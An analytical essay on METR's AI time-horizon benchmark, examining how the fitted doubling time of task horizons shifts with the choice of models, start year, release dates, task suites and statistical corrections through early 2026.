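Kwa attributed the original result to a loss of statistical power. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error by a factor of about 2.3, the square root of 170/32. Using two years of releases instead of six multiplies the error in the slope by another three, for a total factor of 6.9. When Kwa ran the analysis without SWAA and RE-Bench, METR's code produced a result only after he suppressed its errors. The 2024–2025 trend then gave an 80% interval for month-long tasks running from early 2026 to mid-2047.

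The actual release dates support using a long series slightly more strongly than Kwa's estimate does. Dropping the three oldest models reduces the squared spread of the dates to 7% of its full value, which multiplies the error in the slope by $1/\sqrt{0.07}$, or 3.8. If each horizon is typically off the line by half a doubling, independently of the others, the standard error of the doubling time is about 10 days with all eleven models and about 36 days with the eight from GPT-4 onwards.

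That gain in precision is only useful if the old and new models follow the same trend. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 cannot be part of any underlying pattern, because the AI industry changed so much after GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. He reported that removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 gives a much cleaner trend, with a doubling time of about 130 days.

Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the horizons in *AI Doubling Rate* does not reproduce the 130-day figure. It gives 181 days for models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 174 days with o3 included. Also adding the four near-frontier models lowers this only to 167 days. Getting near 130 days requires removing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too. A fit to the frontier models from November 2023 to o3 gives 147 days, and one that starts with GPT-4o gives 114.

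Ruthenis is right that removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes the trend cleaner, but only slightly. The typical distance from the line falls from 0.56 of a doubling with all twelve models to 0.49 without those two. He also found that o3, which had looked like a break from the trend, was roughly in line without them. That is partly true. Removing them from the line through the earlier models raises its prediction for o3 from 48 minutes to just under an hour, still well short of the 94 minutes that METR measured.

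His broader point does not depend on the 130 days. Growth among the three oldest models was slower than the fitted line. The horizon doubled every 287 days on average from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, then doubled more than three times in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This pattern is consistent with the industry speeding up after GPT-3.5.

But the slow start depends heavily on GPT-3.5's horizon, which METR had to infer from shorter and longer tasks. If the horizon were 74 seconds, as the line through the eight later models implies, the average doubling time for the early period would be 227 days. A horizon anywhere from 15 seconds to four minutes is hard to rule out, which allows an early doubling time of between 169 and 425 days. These three measurements therefore cannot show whether progress sped up around the time of ChatGPT.

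Other evidence points to a later change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its own index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Increases in computing power are a plausible reason for steady growth before then. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has doubled every six to ten months, and that it rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025. More money and competition may have sustained that growth without necessarily making it faster.

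METR's strongest evidence for including the old models is that the trend across newer models roughly predicts their horizons. That trend uses HCAST and RE-Bench results from 2023 to 2025, with no SWAA tasks and no models older than GPT-4. When Kwa and colleagues extended it backwards in March 2025, it agreed well with the early horizons. The agreement was looser once they added o3, but still within the margin of error. If SWAA had been badly out of line with the longer suites, the early points would probably have missed the projection by a wide margin, unless a real change in the growth rate cancelled the error.

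A change in the growth rate in 2024 would be a better reason to leave out the old models than anything that happened after GPT-3.5. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would still make the slope more precise, but the slope would describe a six-year average, not the current rate. The same objection would apply to GPT-4. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are indispensable for testing whether horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, because they cover most of that period. They help forecast the next two years only if the growth rate has stayed about the same.

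METR reused the old values for all three models in Time Horizon 1.1. This probably matters little for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the added tasks all come from HCAST, where GPT-3 had already scored zero, and the new set still has 66 SWAA tasks. A new measurement would be most useful for GPT-3.5, but only with more tasks that take people between 15 seconds and four minutes.

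## GPT-4 and fits that start in 2023 or later

A fit without GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 starts with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR reports such fits alongside its full series, and they show much faster growth. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data of January 2026, the horizon doubles every 196.5 days from 2019 on, every 131 days from 2023 on and every 89 days from 2024 on. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes in those data. From there, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in July 2028 if it doubled every 196.5 days, in September 2027 if every 131 days and in February 2027 if every 89 days.

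### GPT-4 as the first point

In the series from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 accounts for only 0.1% of the sum of squared deviations from the average release date. Removing the three older models moves that average to June 2024, 451 days after GPT-4 came out, and raises GPT-4's share to 54%.

The next table shows how this affects the fit. Like the other refits in this section, it uses the Time Horizon 1.0 horizons and the dates in *AI Doubling Rate*, plus METR's horizons for the later models. The calculations are new except where the text attributes a figure to METR.

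| Fit | GPT-4's share of squared spread | Doubling time (days) | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4's horizon halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2025, 11 models | 0.1% | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| 2023 to February 2025, 8 models | 54% | 210 | 162 | 168 |
| 2019 to November 2025, 17 models | 1.6% | 196 | 195 | 194 |
| 2023 to November 2025, 14 models | 38% | 165 | 144 | 151 |

GPT-4's horizon was above the trend set by later models. In the 14 months after its release, the record horizon less than doubled, to GPT-4o's 9.2 minutes. Because GPT-4 is a high first point, it flattens the fitted line and makes growth since 2023 look slower than the later models alone would suggest. A line fitted to the other thirteen models in the fourteen-model fit puts GPT-4 at just under two minutes, about a third of what METR measured.

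### The re-measurement in Time Horizon 1.1

When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell to 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. The doubling time from 2023 on dropped from 165 days to 131, but the doubling time for the hybrid series, which kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, stayed at 196 days.

METR attributes the faster trend to both lower horizons for older models and higher horizons for newer ones. It also notes that the two fits use slightly different sets of models. The January release had no new values for Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all of which had set records, so the newer fit includes eleven frontier models from 2023 on, while the older one includes fourteen. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in February. The table below applies the changes cumulatively, one at a time.

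| Change | Doubling time from 2023 (days) | Doubling time from 2019 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Original horizons, all frontier models | 165.4 | 195.9 |
| Leave out the three models missing from the January release | 164.1 | 198.3 |
| Lower the two versions of GPT-4 | 141.9 | 197.5 |
| Raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 133.7 | 193.3 |
| Lower GPT-4o to 5 minutes | 131.0 | 194.2 |
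| METR's published figure | 130.8 | 196.5 |

The 5-minute horizon for GPT-4o comes from a comparison run METR did on the new tasks. The fits here use the old horizons for four other models, released between June and December 2024. If those horizons fell too, that would explain the small gap remaining in the right-hand column. All four models came out well after the average release date in the long series, so lower horizons for them would flatten its slope. In the short series, their release dates fall on both sides of the average, so their effects would mostly cancel.

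About two-thirds of the drop from 165 to 131 days comes from corrections to the two versions of GPT-4. In the long series, the same two corrections change the result by less than a day. The average date of the hybrid series is 9 November 2023, three days after the second version of GPT-4 came out, so METR's 57% cut to that model's horizon had almost no effect on the slope. In the fit that starts in 2023, this cut contributes more to the drop than any other single change.

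The hybrid figure of 196 days also held steady partly by chance. The higher horizons for recent models would have shortened it by about four days, but the loss of three models and the lower values for 2024 offset that. GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for two-thirds of the hybrid series' spread, and neither point changed, so the figure would have moved little even if the new tasks had shown much faster recent growth. Its stability therefore isn't evidence against a speed-up.

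Even at 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 still lowers the fitted slope. Dropping it from the eleven-model fit shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 107. The November version raises the slope, but it is in the fit only because its horizon of 3.6 minutes is longer than GPT-4's 3.5. If METR had measured it at 3.4 minutes, it would not have counted as a frontier model, and the doubling time would have been 136 days.

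METR's switch from its old software, Vivaria, to Inspect cannot explain the fall in the March 2023 version's horizon, because METR ran that version on Vivaria when OpenAI was about to withdraw the model. The switch may have contributed a little to the November version's fall. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, although the two gave nearly the same result on the new tasks. The lower values may also be unreliable because both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small change in success can change the horizon a lot.

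METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It regards the new set as better but had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The new estimate of 131 days falls just inside the old 95% interval, which begins at 129. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the old ones carried over.

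### The published figures

Anyone quoting a doubling time since 2023 or 2024 has several versions to choose from.

| Data | Newest model or date | From 2019 (days) | From 2023 (days) | From 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 212 | 191, without SWAA | 104 |
| Revised paper | o3 | 207 | 172, without SWAA | 143 |
| Time Horizon 1.0, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
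| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 196.5 | 131 | 89 |
| METR's later results file | April 2026 | 188 | 129 | – |

The last row comes from a chart by Dror Poleg, which quotes METR's fitted values for 26 models. The full-series figure has fallen gradually as new models arrive, while the figure for the fit that starts in 2023 has stayed nearly the same since the tasks changed.

The 191 days in the first row suggests faster growth than the 210 days in the earlier table, although both cover the same period. The difference probably comes from the near-frontier models that Kwa and colleagues included in this fit. Adding the three from early 2024 that did not set a record brings the 210 days down to 187, because they lower the early part of the line and make it steeper. Leaving out SWAA is probably not the reason, because nearly every model since GPT-4 passes almost all of those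 tasks.

The paper's doubling time for 2024 models rose from 104 days to 143 between versions. Adding o3, the only new model in the data, doesn't explain the rise, because o3 lies above the earlier trend and should have shortened the doubling time. For the frontier models from GPT-4o onwards, adding o3 shortens it from 120 days to 114. The more likely cause is a change in which models were included in the fit. A fit to all eight models released in 2024, including the three near-frontier ones, gives 103 days. A fit to the frontier models from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 through o3 gives 142 or 147 days, depending on which of o3's two published horizons is used. If the selection changed in this way, the extra model at the start accounts for most of the difference.

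METR's doubling time of 109 days is also hard to reproduce. The horizons and dates that match METR's 165 and 196 days to within a fraction of a day give 132 days for the twelve frontier models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the three near-frontier models from early 2024 lowers this only to 123 days, so METR presumably fitted a different selection of models. The fall from 109 to 89 days still indicates that the new tasks steepened the trend since 2024, but neither number is a safe estimate of the current pace.

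Kwa and colleagues got an even shorter doubling time, about 70 days, from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects. For the same six models, horizons on METR's own tasks give a doubling time of 155 days. The difference shows how an error at the start can distort a fit over a short period. SWE-bench Verified's annotators had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. When METR had people attempt four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underrating easy tasks lowers the horizons of weak models most. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a seventh of its horizon on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly higher than on METR's tasks.

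### Moving the start one release at a time

The first frontier releases of 2023 and 2024 were both unusual, so starting a fit at the beginning of either year is less neutral than it seems. GPT-4, the first in 2023, was ahead of the trend, while GPT-4o, the first in 2024, was well behind it. The table below shows fits that start at each release in turn and end with Claude Opus 4.5, using the Time Horizon 1.0 values.

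| First model in the fit | Models | Doubling time (days) | First model's share of squared spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17 | 196 | 43% |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 184 | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 | 164 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 165 | 38% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 13 | 144 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 132 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 140 | 26% |
| o1-preview | 10 | 136 | 24% |

The first model's share falls as the start of the fit moves into the period when models were released every month or two. But the total spread shrinks much faster, and for fits that start at o1-preview or later, it is under 3% of the full series' spread.

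The doubling time falls as the start of the fit moves later, until 2024, and then levels off between 132 and 140 days. If growth had been steady, the estimates would scatter around a single value. This was nearly true of the data up to February 2025, when fits starting in 2019 and 2023 gave doubling times of 212 and 210 days. With the later models included, the pattern in the table is roughly what a line would produce if it got steeper at some date and then stayed straight.

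### A line with a bend

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that if growth in 2024 and 2025 kept exceeding the earlier rate, future work should test for a change point. A post on the forum LessWrong later did a simple version of this test on the record-setting models. It compared a single straight line through the logarithm of the horizon with two straight lines that meet at a bend, whose position was also fitted.

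A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the author compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges for extra parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line, and $k$ is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, its level and slope, and a bent line adds a second slope and the date of the bend. For the seventeen frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the straight line has an RSS of 5.24 and a BIC of −14.4. The best bent line has an RSS of 2.07 and a BIC of −24.5, so its closer fit easily outweighs the penalty for two more parameters.

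To check that the result didn't depend on a few models, the author removed a random fifth of the points several thousand times and still found that the bent line clearly fitted better. A commenter with long experience of this kind of regression warned that the position of the bend is usually fragile, and predicted that it would vary by several months. The author then collected the positions from the repeated fits:

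| Percentile | Date of the bend |
|---|---|
| 5th | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | late February 2024 |
| 50th | late April 2024 |
| 75th | early May 2024 |
| 95th | mid-May 2024 |

Half of the bends fall within eleven weeks, and the upper half within about three weeks. The lower tail extends back more than a year. Because 2023.00 is such a round value, it may be the edge of the search range.

The cluster at the late end coincides with the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a low point in the series. A bent line fits best when it bends near a low point and rises more steeply afterwards. The other low point is GPT-3.5, in March 2022. The next table gives the sum of squared distances for a straight line and for lines that bend at one of those two dates.

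| Models in the fit | Straight line | Bend at GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | Bend at GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seventeen | 5.24 | 2.56 | 2.07 |
| Without GPT-4o | 3.79 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
| Without GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 2.54 | 1.15 |
| Without either | 2.35 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

Removing GPT-4o alone moves the better-fitting bend two years earlier. Randomly removing a fifth of the points leaves out GPT-4o in about one trial in five, which would account for a long tail of early dates in the LessWrong results. The speed-up depends less on which points are included than its date does. In every row, a bent line at least halves the sum of squares, and with both low points removed, the best-fitting bend is still in 2024.

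The date of the bend changes the estimate of current growth. With a bend in May 2024, the doubling time falls from 225 days to 134. With a bend in March 2022, it falls from 287 days to 165. Dates between these two, or shortly after May 2024, are also possible. The sum of squares is 2.36 for a bend in January 2024 and 2.51 for one in October 2024, the date Epoch AI gives for METR's series.

Other commenters doubted that BIC was the right way to choose between a straight line and a bend. One suggested starting from subjective odds, for instance 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating them on the data. A BIC gap of 10 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 150, which would turn those odds into roughly 40 to 1 in favour of the bend. That result is overconfident because BIC treats the seventeen horizons as independent, when they all come from overlapping tasks and several come from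 successive versions of the same model. BIC also penalises the search for the best date too little, since a search through many dates has many chances to find one that fits well by luck.

An uneven measuring scale could in principle produce a bend, but correcting this one would make the speed-up look larger. Human minutes are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Yet frontier models took 19 months to get from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes to the 29.6 minutes of the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 13 months to get from there to Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes.

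The cause of the bend is harder to identify. Commenters on LessWrong considered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but several models released before the first of these, o1-preview (September 2024), already lie on the faster branch. Some preferred a broader explanation, that companies had begun using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models that reason at length. Seventeen horizons are too few to distinguish these explanations when the bend could have come several months earlier or later.

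### Which window to use

The main objection to short windows is that the start date is chosen in hindsight. Someone who starts the fit where the chart looks steep will get a short doubling time whether or not the underlying growth rate has changed. A fitted bend has the same weakness, but it uses all the data and picks the date by a stated rule.

It is fairer to choose the starting year first and then test the line on new models. Kwa and colleagues showed a separate trend line for 2024–2025 in March 2025, so 2024 was a published option for the starting year before o3 came out. The next table extends two lines fitted to the frontier models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One starts in 2019 and has a doubling time of 212 days. The other starts with GPT-4o, uses only six models and has a doubling time of 120 days.

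| Later record | Measured horizon (minutes) | Line from 2019 | Line from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 48 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 109 | 63 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | 69 | 154 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 70 | 156 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 98 | 284 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 99 | 293 |

The short line was closer than the long line for all six models, though only barely for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The long line was too low for all six, and by November 2025 it was off by a factor of almost three. A line starting in 2023 would have done little better than the long one, because including GPT-4 lowers its predictions. It predicts 107 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

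This favours the 2024 start, with two reservations. The short line overshot five of the six records, which suggests that its 120-day doubling time was somewhat too short. A list of records also leaves out models that fell short of the record at the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not match GPT-5. Its horizon in September 2025 was 122 minutes, closer to the long line's 83 minutes than to the short line's 212.

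*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which METR had no part in, also shows faster growth. It applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Its series runs from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 24 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at about 38 hours. The horizon doubles every 4.8 months, or about 146 days. GPT-4 accounts for 40% of the squared spread in release dates among the ten models listed, a share similar to that in METR's data. But here it falls almost exactly on the fitted line, and dropping it changes the doubling time only to about 4.9 months. GPT-4's horizon is uncertain, with an interval from 4 to 51 minutes. The doubling time would be 3.9 months with GPT-4 at the low end of that interval and 5.5 months with it at the high end.

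A forecaster who relies on the long window risks predicting too little growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, started from Claude Opus 4.5 and used the 2019–2025 rate to project a record horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. About a month after making a set of forecasts for software engineering, the author found them much too conservative. From the 320-minute horizon in Time Horizon 1.1, the full-series rate gives 22 hours by the end of 2026, and the rate since 2023 gives 45. The published rate since 2024 gives 124 hours, most of a working month.

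Those numbers assume the recent rate continues, and a good fit to 2024 and 2025 cannot show that it will. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents might keep growth fast, but might also have produced a one-off gain that fades once companies have made the easy improvements. A comment on *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gave further reasons for caution about a four-month doubling time. The commenter said that reinforcement learning works best on well-defined tasks like METR's, that in their daily work the gap between such tasks and METR's own codebase was growing, and that progress was slower in most other domains. They expected the trend to break, perhaps when reinforcement learning hit diminishing returns, but had no idea when.

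The evidence favours a recent doubling time well below the full-series figure. On the Time Horizon 1.0 tasks, fits that start at GPT-4o or later give 130 to 140 days, and the bent line with its corner in 2024 gives about the same. The fit from 2023 on those tasks gives a longer doubling time, 165 days, because it includes one early model that was ahead of the trend. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, but GPT-4 accounts for 40% of the spread, and leaving it out would shorten the doubling time to 107 days. A single doubling time "since 2023" is therefore hard to interpret without the task set, the list of models and the result when GPT-4 is left out.

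## The newest frontier models at the end of the line

A new record-setting model barely changes the slope of a fit that starts in 2019, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 still account for two-thirds of the spread in release dates. It changes the slope considerably in a fit that starts in 2024, because it is at the end of a short range of dates. The newest record-setting model also has the least certain horizon in the series, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models.

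### o3 and its release date

OpenAI's o3 was the first model that appeared to break from the long-run trend. Its measured horizon was 94 minutes (110 in the revised paper), compared with the 48 minutes expected from the earlier trend line. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 was above the trend with p = 0.006, which means that if the trend had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about six times in a thousand.

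An ordinary regression test gives weaker evidence. The eleven earlier models typically miss the line fitted to them by half a doubling, and o3 missed it by 0.97 of a doubling. Allowing for uncertainty in the line, o3's miss is 1.7 standard errors, or a two-sided p of about 0.12. With the 110-minute horizon, p falls to 0.06. The two calculations probably differ in what they treat as noise. The regression test uses the models' scatter around the line, including GPT-3.5's miss of a full doubling.

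The measurement also depended on the testing software. On the original tasks, METR got 94 minutes for o3 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. All three values are well above 48 minutes, but one model is not enough to show whether growth had sped up. The next five records are better evidence, and all of them also lay above the old line.

Thane Ruthenis objected that o3's release date was arbitrary. A company decides when to release a finished model, and releasing it a few months earlier or later moves its point sideways on the chart without changing what it can do. Thomas Kwa replied that this is true of any single date, but that early and late releases average out over many models.

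OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, and could have held it back until GPT-5 came out in August 2025. To show the effect of release timing, the table gives the doubling time for each date, with the same models and horizons throughout. Like the other refits in this section, these are new calculations from published horizons.

| Date given to o3 | Fit from GPT-2 to o3 (days) | Fit from GPT-4o to o3 (days) |
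|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 (preview) | 206.0 | 103 |
| 16 April 2025 (release) | 207.5 | 114 |
| 7 August 2025 (release of GPT-5) | 209.8 | 144 |

Kwa is right about the long series, where moving o3's date by eight months changes the doubling time by less than four days. In the seven-model fit from GPT-4o onwards, the same move changes it by 41 days, so Ruthenis's objection is a strong one there.

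Averaging also works only if the delays don't get longer or shorter over time. If every company held its models back for six months, the whole line would move to the right and keep its slope. But if companies released finished models faster each year, the release dates would bunch up towards the end and the line would be too steep.

### How the last points add up

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is the last record in the Time Horizon 1.0 data. The next table shows how three fits change when its horizon of 289 minutes is changed or removed.

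| Fit | Share of squared spread | As measured (days) | Removed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019, 17 models | 4.9% | 196 | 199 | 199 | 193 |
| From 2023, 14 models | 11.3% | 165 | 172 | 175 | 157 |
| From 2024, 12 models | 16.5% | 132 | 136 | 144 | 122 |

Halving or doubling the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the data, changes the doubling time by about three days in the 2019 fit and by ten or twelve days in the 2024 fit. In the 2024 fit, removing the model has less effect than halving its horizon, because it lies only 0.3 of a doubling above the fitted line. Also removing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier, gives a doubling time of 129 days.

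If a forecast starts from the newest model, an error in that model's measured horizon changes both the starting point and the slope. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon, the forecast based on the 2024 fit reaches a working month of 167 hours about 1.8 years after the model's release. If METR had measured a horizon half as long, the forecast would be 2.4 years, and if it had measured one twice as long, 1.4 years. With the 2019 fit, the range is 2.2 to 3.3 years, and nearly all of that spread comes from the change in starting point.

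The late models affect the fitted slope more together than individually. Halving the horizons of all six record-setting models from o3 onwards lengthens the doubling time from 196 days to 212 in the 2019 fit, from 165 to 215 in the 2023 fit and from 132 to 192 in the 2024 fit. Doubling all six horizons shortens it to 182, 134 and 100 days. Even in the 2019 fit, which covers the full series, the six now have a larger combined effect than GPT-2. Halving GPT-2's horizon would shorten the doubling time from 196 days to 187, and doubling it would lengthen it to 205.

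An error shared by the newest models is quite plausible, because their horizons all depend on the same small group of long tasks.

### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more. METR has human timings for five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The original set had 14 tasks of that length, so the number of long tasks more than doubled, while the number with human timings fell from six to five.

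In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR measured how noisy its recorded and estimated task lengths are. It compared different people's times on the same tasks, and estimates with the times people later recorded. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that METR puts at eight hours could therefore easily be a two-hour task.

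The extra tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 at first made the estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under Time Horizon 1.0 to 2.3 times under Time Horizon 1.1. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, with the upper end 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

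For a model with a one-hour horizon, plenty of tasks are shorter than an hour and plenty are longer, and together they determine where the logistic curve falls to a success rate of one half. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, almost all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, and none is longer than about 30 hours. The estimate of the halfway point then depends largely on how fast success declines among shorter tasks, so the horizon is sensitive to the curve's steepness $\beta$.

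Rearranging the odds formula shows how sensitive. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length $t$, its 50% horizon is

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A shallower curve, meaning a lower $\beta$, lengthens the horizon of a model that succeeds at most of the tasks and shortens that of a model that fails most of them. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours with a $\beta$ of 1 and 5.7 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.8. If it succeeds at only 20% of them, the same change in $\beta$ shortens its horizon from 15 minutes to 11.

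### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

When METR tested its assumptions in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, so the choice of assumptions affected that model most. The table lists the main results. The figure for a shared steepness is calculated from METR's noise-corrected value and the percentage change METR gives.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As reported | 11 h 59 min |
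| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| One steepness for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a better record on short tasks counterintuitively takes three hours off its horizon. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, where the logistic curve would normally predict near-certain success. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

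METR tried several other curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, and another has much thicker tails than the logistic curve. Reasonable choices of curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

Using one steepness for all models lowers the published horizon by nearly a third. This version deserves particular weight because it predicted best when METR tested each curve by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the model's results on it. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared steepness beat METR's standard method on 11 of them.

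METR has published the instructions and solutions for about 15% of the suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks that remain in it. Leaving out these public tasks changes the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6.

RE-Bench accounts for almost all of that cut. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on between 0% and 50% of its attempts at four of the five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% of its attempts at one of those four and on every attempt at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks all involve optimisation, which Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at. The most likely explanation is therefore that this strength is real and added several hours to the model's horizon through only a handful of tasks.

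Random error is more likely to have inflated the longest recorded task lengths than shorter ones, so some tasks that METR counts as very long are really shorter. Models that solve these tasks get horizon estimates that are too high.

To estimate the effect, METR added more random noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a set with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%. When it added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. A simpler check, which counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

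Noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would therefore lower only the horizons at the end of the line, which would flatten the fitted slope.

Some corrections would raise horizons instead. METR averages only people's successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That would change the level of the whole series much more than its slope, because the smallest and largest increases differ by only a fifth of a doubling.

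The next table shows how much the doubling time depends on the horizon used for Claude Opus 4.6. It adds the model to the Time Horizon 1.1 records up to Claude Opus 4.5, with older values where METR did not publish new ones. The earlier horizons predate METR's March correction, and the fits leave out the other models METR added in early 2026, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the doubling times themselves. For example, the 2024 column starts at 102 days, while METR's own figure was 89.

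| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | From 2019 (days) | From 2023 (days) | From 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the fit | 194 | 131 | 102 |
| 12 hours, as reported | 187 | 125 | 101 |
| 7 h 11 min, private tasks only | 189 | 130 | 108 |
| 5.3 hours, bottom of the interval | 191 | 134 | 113 |
| 66 hours, top of the interval | 178 | 110 | 84 |

Using Claude Opus 4.6's private-task horizon instead of its published one changes the doubling time fitted from 2019 onward by only two days, but it changes how the model compares with the recent trend. The line fitted from 2023 through Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a horizon of about 6 hours 40 minutes for February 2026. The published horizon of 12 hours is well above that line and suggests that growth is speeding up again, while the private-task horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes is almost exactly on it. Five public tasks are weak evidence for choosing between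 these two readings.

### The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026

METR had already removed one error that stretched the top of the series, the mistaken penalty on steep curves. Instead of simply choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that made each model's results most likely, the logistic fit had maximised

$$C \cdot \log L - \beta^2,$$

where $\log L$ is the weighted log-likelihood, the measure of how well the curve fits the results, and $C$ was set to 10. The second term is the penalty. Statisticians use such terms, known as regularisation, to stop a fit from chasing noise, but here METR had no good reason to pull the steepness towards zero.

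The resulting shallow curves lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models', for the reason the one-hour example shows. This made the fitted slope of horizon growth too steep. METR fixed the mistake by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off all six records from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 in the Time Horizon 1.0 data gives a rough upper limit for its effect on the slope. The doubling time lengthens from 196 days to 201 in the fit from 2019, from 165 to 179 in the fit from 2023, and from 132 to 146 in the fit from 2024. The real change should be smaller, because 20% was the largest cut.

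The mistake had exaggerated the speed of recent growth, but growth had sped up even without it. New releases soon outweighed the correction, and the doubling times in METR's results file from April 2026 were slightly shorter than those from January.

### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, drawing on a report by The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

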